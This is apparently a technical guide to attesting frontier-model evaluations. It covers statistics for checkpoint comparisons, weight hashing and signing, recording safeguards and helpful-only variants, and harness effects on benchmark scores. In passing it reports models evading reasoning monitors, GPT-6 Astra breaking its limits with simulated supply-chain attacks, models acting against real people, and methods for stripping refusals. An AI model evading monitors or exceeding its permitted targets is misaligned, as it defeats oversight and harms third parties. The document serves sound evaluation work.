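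The intervals also depend on whether the questions are treated as fixed or as a sample, and attestations should disclose which. For its dangerous-capability tests on o3-mini, OpenAI treated the set of questions as fixed and calculated only the uncertainty from repeated attempts. It warned that this can understate the uncertainty when a dataset is very small. The calculation for K treats the questions as a sample, which is the appropriate choice if the claim is about an ability rather than about these 200 questions.

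### Comparing the checkpoints item by item

It remains to ask how much the model changed. If the evaluator had used a different set of 200 items for each checkpoint, the approximate interval for the difference would be:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. The result is a rise of 6 points with an interval from −3.7 to 15.7. The interval includes both zero and a rise of 15 points, so the comparison is too imprecise to show whether the checkpoints differ. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore not establish that the March result still applies.

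The evaluator in fact used the same items twice and can do better. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a checklist that advises evaluators to keep the result for every item, and to report the changes in each direction where they could cancel out in the total. For K the results might look like this:

| | K-1 right | K-1 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-rc2 right | 74 | 10 | 84 |
| K-rc2 wrong | 22 | 94 | 116 |
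| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

K-1 gained 22 items that K-rc2 had failed and lost 10 that K-rc2 had got right. The other 168 did not change. If g is the number gained and l the number lost, the paired difference is (g − l)/n, which is 12/200 or 6 points, and its approximate 95% interval is:

(g − l)/n ± 1.96 × √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

This gives an interval of 0.5 to 11.5 points, which is narrower because items that are easy or hard for both checkpoints no longer add noise. The interval only just excludes zero, and this is weak evidence of an improvement. An exact test, which calculates the probability that 32 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 10, gives a p-value of 0.0501, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. K-1 probably improved, by somewhere between almost nothing and 11 points.

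The two totals are not enough for this calculation. If K-1 had gained 52 items and lost 40, the totals would still have been 84 and 96, but the interval would have run from −3.4 to 15.4. An attestation that compares two checkpoints should therefore give the numbers of items gained and lost. Publishing these counts reveals nothing about the secret questions.

Some of the 32 changes would have happened without any new training, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run. The evaluator can measure this by running K-rc2 twice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that grade other models' answers. Compared with rerunning the same version, moving to a new version raised the rate at which verdicts flipped by 12, 35 and 14 points for judges from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Those sizes may not apply to questions about hacking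 or biology, but the evaluator can use the same design. When the same checkpoint is run twice, gains and losses should roughly balance, so an excess of gains larger than chance would produce points to a real change.

A small rerun gives only a rough estimate of how much the score changed. Suppose the evaluator had repeated only 50 items on K-1 and found 4 gained and 4 lost. The estimated change would be zero, plus or minus about 11 points, and a rise of 11 points would take K-rc2's 42% to 53%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* found that about 24 well-chosen items could be enough to check a stable judge, but it recommends a much larger check for results near a threshold.

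### How large a test would need to be

To support carry-over with numbers, the evaluator has to choose the largest rise that would be tolerable and then show that the true rise is smaller. Suppose that the limit, d, is 5 points. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance of wrongly excluding a rise that is really that large, and wants an 80% chance of success if the checkpoints are in fact equally capable. With different items for each checkpoint, the number of items needed per checkpoint is about:

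n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here 1.645 corresponds to the one-sided 5% level and 0.842 to 80% power. With p at 45%, midway between the two scores, and d at 0.05, n is about 1,225. The evaluator would need that many items for each checkpoint, which is six times the length of K's secret test. With only 200 items each, the chance of success would be about 26%, even if the checkpoints were equally good.

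The evaluator needs far fewer items if both checkpoints are tested on the same ones. The share of items whose result changes then replaces the term 2p(1 − p). In K's case that share was 32 out of 200, or 16%, so about 396 shared items would be enough, and the existing 200 would give about a 55% chance of success. The reduction is smaller when the checkpoints are less similar, because the evaluator needs more items as more results change in either direction.

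An evaluator may be unable to get even 396 items for a secret test that experts write by hand. In that case, the evaluator can report K-1's own score with its interval and present the March result as applying only to K-rc2. This takes the same 200 runs on K-1 as the paired comparison, and it tells readers how K-1 performs, which is more likely to be what they want to know.

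## Identifying the weights by a cryptographic hash

The evaluator compared K-rc2 with K-1 item by item because the weights might have changed between the March test and the release. Comparing hashes of the weight files can show whether the weights changed without any need for testing, because a hash changes if any bit of the files changes. Two people who hash the same files in the same way get the same value. A hash also avoids a weakness of names like "K-rc2", which are reliable only if the developer never reuses them.

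### What a hash function does

A hash function turns an input of any length into a value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one letter of the input produces a value with no visible relation to the old one. For example, the value for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the value for "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

There are far more possible files than 256-bit hashes, so some different files must share a hash. The method works because nobody can feasibly find them. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) puts the collision resistance of SHA-256 at 128 bits, which means that finding any two inputs with the same hash should take about 2^128 attempts. At a billion billion attempts a second, this would take roughly ten trillion years. Finding other weights that match one particular hash would take about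 2^256 attempts. The lower figure applies to a dishonest developer, who could prepare both models, a harmless one for the evaluator and another for the public.

### Hashing a model stored in many files

Developers usually split a large model into many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, recommends pieces of around 20 gigabytes and accepts no single file above 50. To get one value for the whole model, the evaluator or developer goes through four steps:

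1. Fix the list of files, their order and the number format. The same weights have different hashes if someone saves them with 32 bits per number instead of 16, or splits them into larger pieces.
2. Hash each file.
3. Combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. This means joining neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until only one value, called the root, remains.
4. Sign the root.

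Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, so this example uses a toy hash function that gives each file a number from 0 to 96. We combine two hashes by multiplying the left one by 10, adding the right one, and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. K-rc2 has four files. The last column shows the result after someone has changed the tokenizer, the file that controls how the software splits text into pieces.

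| | Original | Tokenizer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 17 | 17 |
| Weights, part 2 | 42 | 42 |
| Tokenizer | 8 | 11 |
| Architecture file | 63 | 63 |
| Both weight files combined | 18 | 18 |
| Tokenizer and architecture combined | 46 | 76 |
| Root | 32 | 62 |

The change to one small file alters the root, but the value for the two weight files remains 18. The root also depends on the order of the files, so swapping the two weight files in the original list would change it from 32 to 51.

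The tree also lets someone check one file without seeing the others. A regulator who has only the original tokenizer can hash it to 8, take the values 63 and 18 from the developer, and work up to the signed root of 32. With 100 files, she would need at most seven such values. A developer can therefore prove that a tokenizer belongs to the attested model without handing over any weights. (The toy function would be useless for this in practice, because with only 97 possible values anyone could quickly find a different file with the same hash.)

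Two honest people can get different hashes for the same model if their procedures differ slightly. Slides from a July 2026 meeting of the IETF (2026), the main standards body for the internet, describe a test in which seven groups tried to make their signed records work together. One group found "the hard way" that it had to hash an identifier's raw bytes, not its hexadecimal spelling.

Signers can do without a tree. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing a manifest, which is a list of the files' hashes in a standard form. The signer can also compute a root hash, which gives other documents the single value that an evaluation attestation needs to refer to the whole model. For extremely large models, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of each file separately. Sharif instead hashes the blocks of weights layer by layer, which should give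 the same root however the developer splits the files. Sigstore's open-source tool *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) can hash files and portions of files, but not individual blocks of weights.

Hashing takes little time compared with running an evaluation. A model with a trillion 16-bit (two-byte) parameters takes up 2 terabytes. Hashing it in a single stream at 2 gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes. An older benchmark by Sigstore suggests this is about right. On a machine with 48 virtual processors, signing a 14-gigabyte model took 12.2 seconds with one method and 2.1 seconds with another that hashed 1-gigabyte portions in parallel. At the same rates, 2 terabytes would take about 29 minutes with the first method and 5 minutes with the second. On a small machine with two virtual processors, signing the 14-gigabyte model took just over two minutes, so 2 terabytes would take about five hours.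 Sigstore ran each test only once, and storage speed could change the figures for such a large model, but hashing would not delay a release by much.

### What the hash has to cover

Someone can change a model's behaviour without touching its main weight files. The hashed list should therefore include several other items:

- Adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers load on top of the main ones. If the hash covers only the main files, a host can add an adapter that removes refusals and still show a matching value. The list should include every adapter, or the attestation should state that there were none.
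- The tokenizer. With a different one, the same weights can receive different input for the same question.
- The architecture file. It contains the number and size of the layers, among other settings. IETF's *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), a draft for describing AI agents, has separate hashes for the weights and the architecture.
- The numerical precision. The stored files have a certain precision, but some software converts the weights to fewer bits while loading them. The hash of the files then stays the same although the model runs on different numbers, so the evaluator also has to record the precision used in the test.

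One signature should cover the entire list. Red Hat warns that if the developer signs each file separately, users can mix files from different versions and every signature will still be valid. In its example of signing the full list, Red Hat signs a small model and then deletes config.json. The signature check then fails, even though the weights are intact.

The person checking a model should also look for files that are not on the list, since an extra adapter would leave every listed hash unchanged. CoSAI suggests that sites hosting models could reject uploads with unlisted components. An evaluator can reasonably leave out some files, such as version-control data, which Sigstore's tool ignores by default. But a hash can't reveal changes to a file it doesn't cover, so the attestation should state what the evaluator excluded.

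### Quantized copies and the size of a change

A quantized copy of a model uses fewer bits per weight, so its files have a different hash, but it may still behave almost like the original. A short round of training that removes a model's refusals may change its weights only slightly and its answers a great deal. This also produces a new hash, and nobody can tell from the hashes which change was larger.

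A match is therefore much more informative than a mismatch. If K-1 had the same hash as K-rc2, computed over the same complete list, the evaluator could say that the developer had released the tested files unchanged. If the hashes differed, the evaluator would know only that something in the files had changed, and would have to rerun the test to learn that the score had gone from 84 to 96.

CoSAI says that whoever retrains, fine-tunes or quantizes a model must generate a new signature. Sharif proposes a record that links a quantized copy to its source model. The record contains the hashes of both models, the quantization method and tool, and, for each layer, the largest difference and the mean squared difference between the original and quantized weights. Verifiers should reject a copy if these differences exceed a limit for the quantization method.

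These error figures need checking. Sharif's sample record gives a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003 for the same layer, which is impossible because the mean squared error cannot exceed the square of the largest error, 0.00000144. The numbers only illustrate the format, but a program that checked such records properly would have to reject this one.

Even correct figures describe the weights and not the behaviour. Sharif also cites research on malicious models that look harmless at full precision but misbehave once quantized, with a success rate of 88.7%. An evaluator who tested the full-precision model would therefore need some test results from the quantized copy before extending the attestation to it. To check only that the copy comes from the attested weights, someone with access to them can repeat the quantization with the same tool and settings and compare hashes,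 if the tool gives identical output each time.

### Plain hashes and salted commitments

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, the developer publishes a plain hash of the weights with the results. Nobody can recover the weights by inverting the hash or by guessing terabytes of numbers, but anyone who already has a copy can confirm that it is genuine. If a thief offers K's weights for sale, a buyer can hash the files and compare the value with the one in the certificate. An investigator can confirm a leak the same way.

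If the developer publishes the full manifest, the buyer can confirm each file separately. Publishing only the root hash makes verification harder, because the buyer then needs the complete set of files in the right order and format.

Plain hashes of short texts are much less safe. Suppose a developer wants to keep a safeguard setting secret for now and publishes the SHA-256 value of "classifiers off". A reader can hash "classifiers on" and "classifiers off" and see which matches. She could also check a list of a million possible settings quickly.

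A salted commitment prevents this. The developer chooses a long random number r, called the salt, and publishes

C = SHA-256(r ‖ m)

where m is the secret text and ‖ means that one follows the other. With a 256-bit salt, a reader who guesses m correctly still can't confirm it, because she would also have to guess r. Later the developer reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute C. The developer can't substitute a different setting at that point, because it would need another pair of inputs with the same hash. Each secret needs its own salt, since revealing a shared one would expose the others to guessing. The evaluator should also keep a copy of r and m, or the developer could avoid an embarrassing disclosure by claiming to have lost the salt.

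A plain hash can also reveal secret test questions. Sharif proposes that a provider sign each answer together with a plain hash of the prompt. If an evaluator published such records from a secret test, a developer could hash a list of suspected questions and learn which ones the evaluator had asked, as long as the wording matched exactly.

A plain hash is usually better for the weights. Readers can compare the values in two documents themselves, whereas two salted commitments to the same weights look unrelated until someone reveals the salts. Some developers will dislike plain hashes because they also show when two products share the same weights. A developer worried about leaks could publish a salted commitment and give the plain hash and the salt to the evaluator or a regulator, but the public would then depend on the evaluator or regulator to make the comparison. A salt has no benefit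 for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files.

### Who should compute the hash, and when

An evaluator that has the files should compute the hash itself, just before loading the model for the test. CoSAI gives similar advice to users of signed models, and tells producers to sign as early as possible because an insider could alter the files between the end of training and publication. The evaluator can hash the files again after the last test to detect whether they were replaced in the meantime. On release day, someone, ideally the evaluator, has to hash the released files by the same procedure.

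An evaluator that works through the developer's API doesn't have the weight files, so it can only copy the hash that the developer supplies. Suppose the evaluator of K-rc2 asks for the hash on 20 March, while finishing the paperwork, and the developer sends the hash of K-1, by mistake or on purpose. The certificate will then match the released model, although the evaluator never tested it. This is worse than having no hash, because a reader who checks the value will wrongly think she has confirmed that the released model was tested.

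The evaluator should get the hash before the first test, with the developer's signature and an independent timestamp. This prevents the developer from choosing the value after seeing the score or finishing the release. The developer could still serve different weights from the ones it hashed, so the certificate should state that the developer reported the value and that the evaluator did not compute it. An inspector who later gains access to the weights may be able to show that the reported value was false.

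The evaluator's staff could also hash the model files on the developer's computers. They would then know the hash of those files, but not whether the API used them. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, warns that a model hash does not by itself prove that anyone loaded or ran the model. Proving that requires further evidence, such as a hardware attestation.

### Model signing in practice

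The most developed scheme is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that contains a list of every file in the model with its hash, and one signature over that list. The signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets together. To verify a model, the software checks the signature, hashes the files again, and compares the results with the signed list.

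Signers can use an ordinary key, a certificate or Sigstore's "keyless" method, which issues a short-lived certificate to someone who logs in with an existing account. The public version of Sigstore also records each signing in an append-only log with a timestamp, which could help show that a hash existed before the release. Developers can also run a private version, which may suit an unreleased checkpoint.

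Anyone can sign K's files with their own key, and the signature will be mathematically valid, so readers have to check whose key it is. CoSAI therefore ties each signed claim to an identity and lets consumers decide which identities to trust. Its examples include a signed claim that a model achieved a certain test score, which is close to an evaluation attestation. But in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues still listed support for custom fields in the signature file as a future feature, so an evaluator would have had to put the result in a separate document that cites the model's hash.

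According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated OMS. Both distribute model files for download, so users can hash what they receive. A customer who uses a closed model through an API has no files to hash, so she cannot check the model against the developer's OMS signature, even if that signature is valid.

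Several newer proposals address parts of this problem. Some are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless the author renews them. RFCs are published documents, and the two below are on the IETF's standards track.

| Document | What it offers | Status on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif's draft | Layer-by-layer weight hashes and records for quantized copies | First version, from 31 March; expired on 2 October |
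| Tsyrulnikov's draft | A model hash inside a signed record of a single answer | Third version, from 5 July; informational; expires on 6 January 2027 |
| *EAT-AI-Agents* | Separate weight and architecture hashes, each labelled with its algorithm | Draft from February; past six months unless renewed |
| RFC 9942 | A common format for Merkle-tree proofs | Published on 30 June |
| RFC 9995 | A way to sign a document's hash instead of the document | Published on 13 July |

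With RFC 9995, an evaluator could sign the hash of a confidential report and let others verify the signature without reading the report. But both RFCs are general tools, and neither defines which files make up a model or how to order them. Tsyrulnikov's draft has an optional field for the hashing method. If that field is empty, verifiers should treat the hash as an opaque value that they can only compare with a known one. An evaluator who wants others to be able to recompute a weight hash should therefore include the method in the attestation, including the algorithm, the files, their order and the rule for combining them.

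## Recording which safeguards were active and whether a helpful-only variant was used

Two evaluators can test weights with the same hash and get very different scores, for example because a classifier blocked most of the answers for one evaluator and the developer switched it off for the other. The hash covers the model's files but not the software that screens requests and answers. A helpful-only variant has different weights and so a different hash, but people may still quote its score under the product's name. In both cases, readers need a record of the safeguards to interpret the result.

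### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Refusal training changes the model's weights. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) mentions two common methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's judgements of its answers.

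A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed this method on open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. In a test log, a filtered model gives wrong answers instead of declining, because it lacks the knowledge. Training it to comply with every request would not give it that knowledge.

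Other safeguards are outside the weights, and the system prompt can be one of them. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that changes to the system prompt of its claude.ai chatbot largely dealt with this. A company building its own product on the same weights would not automatically get that fix.

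This group also includes classifiers, and monitors that check for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. Some monitors read the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade such monitors, largely in tests where OpenAI had told the models to try. Providers can also watch accounts over time and suspend suspicious ones. An evaluator who sends 200 questions about weapons will look like a suspicious customer, so the provider may have to exempt the account. The evaluator should record the exemption, because ordinary customers don't have one.

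Bowen and colleagues point out that a refusal can come from the model's weights or from a separate classifier. The two may look identical to the user. When Fable 5's new classifiers block a request, the API returns a reason and a category, so an evaluator can count these blocks separately from the model's own refusals.

### How developers make helpful-only variants

Bowen and colleagues use the term "pre-mitigation model" for a version that has no safety measures and refuses nothing. Many developers may teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests in the same round of training. Despite what the term implies, they then have no checkpoint from before safety training that they could use, and have to make a helpful-only variant separately.

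One way to make a helpful-only variant is to repeat the post-training without the refusal examples. Another is to train the finished model further to comply. Bowen and colleagues tested variants of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models trained in this second way. The variants refused far less often and kept their accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions.

Evaluators test a helpful-only variant to measure what a malicious user could get from the model after defeating its refusals. A user might do this with a jailbreak or through a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Someone could also steal the weights. The thief wouldn't face the developer's classifiers but would still have to overcome the refusal training, perhaps by training the model further. A helpful-only result is therefore most informative about stolen weights that the thief retrains, or about a model whose weights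 anyone can download. It probably overstates what a customer can get through a well-guarded API, because a jailbreak may work on some questions and fail on others.

Even so, a helpful-only variant's score can be too low. McCaslin and colleagues cite two tests on which o1 did better with its mitigations than without them. The developer may have given the variant less post-training than the product, leaving it worse at following instructions, or the training to comply may have damaged other abilities. The variant may also still refuse some requests. Bowen and colleagues found that models "without guardrails" kept refusing in Meta's hacking tests. With a small test, chance alone could reverse the order of two scores.

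On harmless subjects, where neither version refuses, the helpful-only variant should do at least as well as the safety-trained model. An evaluator can check this by giving both versions ordinary chemistry questions about as hard as the secret test. If the variant does clearly worse on these, its score on the dangerous questions is probably too low as well.

### The case for reporting results with and without mitigations

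Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should publish both kinds of result because the right decision depends on the combination:

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capabilities found without mitigations | Probably safe through an API or as open weights | May be safe to release, but later, more capable models will need better safeguards |
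| Dangerous capabilities found without mitigations | May be safe through a restricted API, if the developer protects the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

They illustrated this with four models. They had no access to helpful-only variants, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the ordinary models to answer. To measure refusals, they turned some of these into 39 open-ended questions that a safety classifier rated as unsafe.

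| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar compliance rates, although o1 was far more accurate on the chemistry questions. GPT-4o was about as accurate as o1 but complied with dangerous requests much more often. Either measure alone would miss one of these differences, which is a convincing argument for using both. The figures are rough, however, because with 39 questions a compliance rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. A good score on multiple-choice questions also doesn't show that a model could help with laboratory work. Bowen and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration, not a safety assessment.

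They also discuss the objection that one result can be enough. If a model can't do anything dangerous even without mitigations, its developer can argue for releasing it without testing how often it refuses. They reply that refusal tests also show whether the safeguards will be ready for the next model. That is a good reason for a developer to run both tests, but an evaluator who certifies only that a model lacks dangerous abilities doesn't need refusal tests. The evaluator still has to identify the configuration, since readers can't otherwise tell which argument the result supports.

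A more practical objection is that a helpful-only variant is dangerous, and a developer who makes one for testing creates something worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues recommend strict security and limited access. These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, and the risk grows with the model's abilities. Where the danger is too great, the developer can instead switch off the classifiers and count the remaining refusals, which gives part of the same information without creating new weights.

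An early 2025 survey of published reports found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safety mitigations, and that outside evaluators mostly had access only to models with them. OpenAI's o1 system card was the best example it found of reporting both. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version for weapons tests but didn't disclose how often that version refused. Outside access has since improved in some cases. Anthropic now gives external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and AISI can have developers switch off their cyber classifiers.

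STREAM's criterion 3(ii) calls for a report to specify which safety mitigations were active during testing and how the evaluators adapted their elicitation (the methods they used to draw out the model's full ability), for example by rewording questions to avoid refusals. Criterion 3(i) already requires the developer to classify the safeguards as full, reduced or minimal. Naming each safeguard clarifies that classification, since "reduced" could mean that one classifier was off or that only one was on.

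### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic gave one set of weights two product names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers for high-risk subjects such as hacking and biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of vetted partners. It has the same weights as Fable 5 and therefore the same safety training, so it is not a helpful-only variant.

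A weight hash can't distinguish Mythos 5 from Fable 5, but their results can differ greatly. On hacking tests, Mythos 5 scores far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers pass the hacking requests they detect to that model. Much of Fable 5's hacking score therefore comes from a model with different weights, so an attestation for Fable 5 also has to identify the fallback model.

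The result also depends on how the evaluator accesses the product. Anthropic's apps switch to the fallback model automatically, while its main API blocks the request by default but lets developers choose to have the fallback model answer it. The same hacking test could therefore produce Opus-level answers in the app and mostly blocked requests through the API, both under the name "Fable 5". The fallback rule also works like an alias, since it selects the most recent Claude Opus model. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, the rule would have selected different weights even if Fable 5's own weights stayed the same.

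Anthropic sensibly chooses which configuration to test based on the question, and labels the choice throughout the card, but the labels can be incorrect. On 11 June, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also reported that it had changed the behaviour of a safeguard against using the model to develop competing frontier systems, and had revised the card to match. An entry such as "Fable 5, standard safeguards" would therefore be ambiguous without a date or version for the safeguards.

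### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI can switch off developers' cyber classifiers to measure a model's capabilities, but in its test of GPT-6 Astra it did so to study how the model behaves. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. AISI gave OpenAI's models simulated hacking exercises with limits on what they could target, and counted how often they broke those limits by tampering with outside software.

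AISI tested Astra before its public release. Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed none, although AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. All the activity was simulated.

These rates are for the models with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. AISI thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but it ran no comparison with them on. The 29.2% therefore does not show how often the public product would complete such an attack. With the classifiers on, the rate could be much lower, and the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol could be larger or smaller.

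The configuration was still a good choice. AISI wanted to know what Astra tends to do, and active classifiers could have hidden this. A helpful-only variant would have been less suitable because it lacks some of the safety training that helps shape a model's behaviour. Souly and colleagues report that Astra sometimes recognised that its surroundings were simulated and warn that this may have contributed to its behaviour, which is the main doubt about the result.

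The methodology section describes an endpoint that gave full access to the model's reasoning and had no cyber safeguards. It does not name the checkpoint, an omission that matters because the test was carried out before release.

AISI gives a clearer warning in its report on a July 2026 incident, in which models under evaluation acted against real people and organisations. The models had open internet access and no cyber classifiers, and AISI writes that this combination "is not reflective of how frontier models are made available to the general public". An evaluator could put a similar sentence beside a score. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers for every model in its follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), so the models were at least compared under the same classifier setting.

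A summary can leave out which safeguards were disabled. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run, with their "safeguards" disabled. A reader can't tell from that word whether OpenAI only switched off classifiers or also supplied weights without refusal training.

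### Three certificates for K-rc2

Suppose that in March the evaluator of K-rc2 ran the 200 secret questions on three configurations. The score of 84 in the earlier calculations came from the configuration with classifiers off.

| Configuration | Correct answers | 95% interval | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards on | 6 (3%) | 1.1% to 6.4% | K-rc2 |
| Classifiers off | 84 (42%) | 35.2% to 48.8% | K-rc2 |
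| Helpful-only variant, classifiers off | 90 (45%) | 38.1% to 51.9% | K-rc2-ho, with its own hash |

(The interval for 6 correct answers comes from an exact method, because the usual approximation is unreliable so close to zero.)

A test with all safeguards on lets the evaluator certify that a person who asks such questions directly will rarely get a correct answer. The result is weak evidence of what the model knows and, unless the evaluator tried to bypass the safeguards, of what a determined attacker could get. For an attacker who gets around the classifiers, the score of 84 is a better guide.

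With classifiers off, the evaluator can certify the earlier finding that K-rc2's success rate is below the danger threshold of 50%. That result is relevant to vetted customers with fewer restrictions and to a thief who uses the weights without modifying them.

The helpful-only variant also got fewer than 100 questions right, with a score of 90, but its interval includes 50%. The evaluator can therefore certify the score, but not that the variant's success rate is below the threshold. If the developer plans to release K's weights, or worries that a thief will retrain them, the helpful-only result is the most relevant of the three.

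A certificate with the correct hash and a score of 3% would be accurate, but it would badly mislead anyone who read the score as a measure of ability. The difference between 84 and 90 does not show that refusal training lowered the score. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a difference of 3 percentage points, with an interval from −6.7 to 12.7, which includes zero. Comparing the runs item by item might narrow the interval.

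An evaluator without a helpful-only variant can still get some of this information from the log. Suppose that, with classifiers off, K-rc2 refused 8 of the 116 questions it failed. Answering all 8 correctly would have raised its score to 92, or 46%, with an interval reaching 52.9%. The evaluator would then know that the success rate without refusals might be above the threshold. This method misses cases in which the model gives a deliberately vague or incomplete answer instead of refusing.

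### What to record

The evaluator usually has to rely on the developer to switch a classifier off, but can check the setting by sending a harmless prompt that is known to trigger the classifier. This prompt should not come from the secret test. Sending it before, after and at random points during the test would reveal many mistakes, such as a classifier that came back on halfway through, but would not prove that the setting was right for every question.

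For each configuration, the safeguard part of the record should contain:

- The type of weights, either safety-trained or helpful-only, with their identifier and hash. For a helpful-only variant, the evaluator should add which checkpoint it corresponds to, how the developer made it, and how it compared with the safety-trained model on harmless questions.
- Any removal of dangerous knowledge, such as filtering of the training data. The evaluator will normally have to attribute this to the developer.
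- The system prompt, or a salted commitment to it if the text is confidential.
- Each classifier and monitor, with its version, its subject, whether it was on, and whether it blocked, flagged or redirected a request. If it redirected requests, the record also needs the identifier of the model that received them.
- The account's status, including any exemption from classifiers, monitoring or suspension.
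- Any attempts to get past the safeguards, such as jailbreaks or reworded questions, and how many tries the evaluator allowed.
- The number of refusals by the model, blocks by classifiers and answers from a fallback model. These should appear next to the score.
- The differences from the safeguards that users have at release, with the date of the comparison. If the product is not out yet, as with K-1 in March, the evaluator should write "not yet known".

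## Recording the scaffold, tools and inference settings

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September 2026, gives the model a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which models play unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The model and the set of games were the same, but the harnesses differed in how much of its earlier work Astra could use.

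With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it selected as it played. The Provider Adapter harness used two features that OpenAI designed for its models. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The other, compaction, condenses the older part of a long conversation so the model can keep using it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
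|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every provider's model gets the same minimal interface. It uses the other harness to find out how well a model does with the features its own provider built. Someone who had seen only the right-hand column would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters on this benchmark, while the left-hand column suggests that it matters a lot. (Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain why "none" beat "low".)

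The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. GPT-5.6 Sol used the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

OpenAI argued in July that the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup understated its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness had discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.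 OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use the settings in its own products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standardized approach without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but its argument is sound for measuring what customers get. ARC Prize's choice makes more sense for ranking models, although the same interface can suit some of them better than others. Either way, the evaluator should record what the model could see of its earlier turns, whether the harness kept hidden reasoning, what happened when the history became too long, and the unit of any limit. OpenAI's version allowed 175,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) instead of characters. This made little difference for game grids, but in ordinary English a token averages about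 four characters.

### Prompts, effort, budgets and attempts

A system prompt can favour some models even when all of them receive the same text. ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models, unlike others, often replied with only a game action and left themselves no notes. In June it rewrote the prompt to explain that context would be carried forward (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000, but it linked to the exact edit in its code so readers can see what changed.

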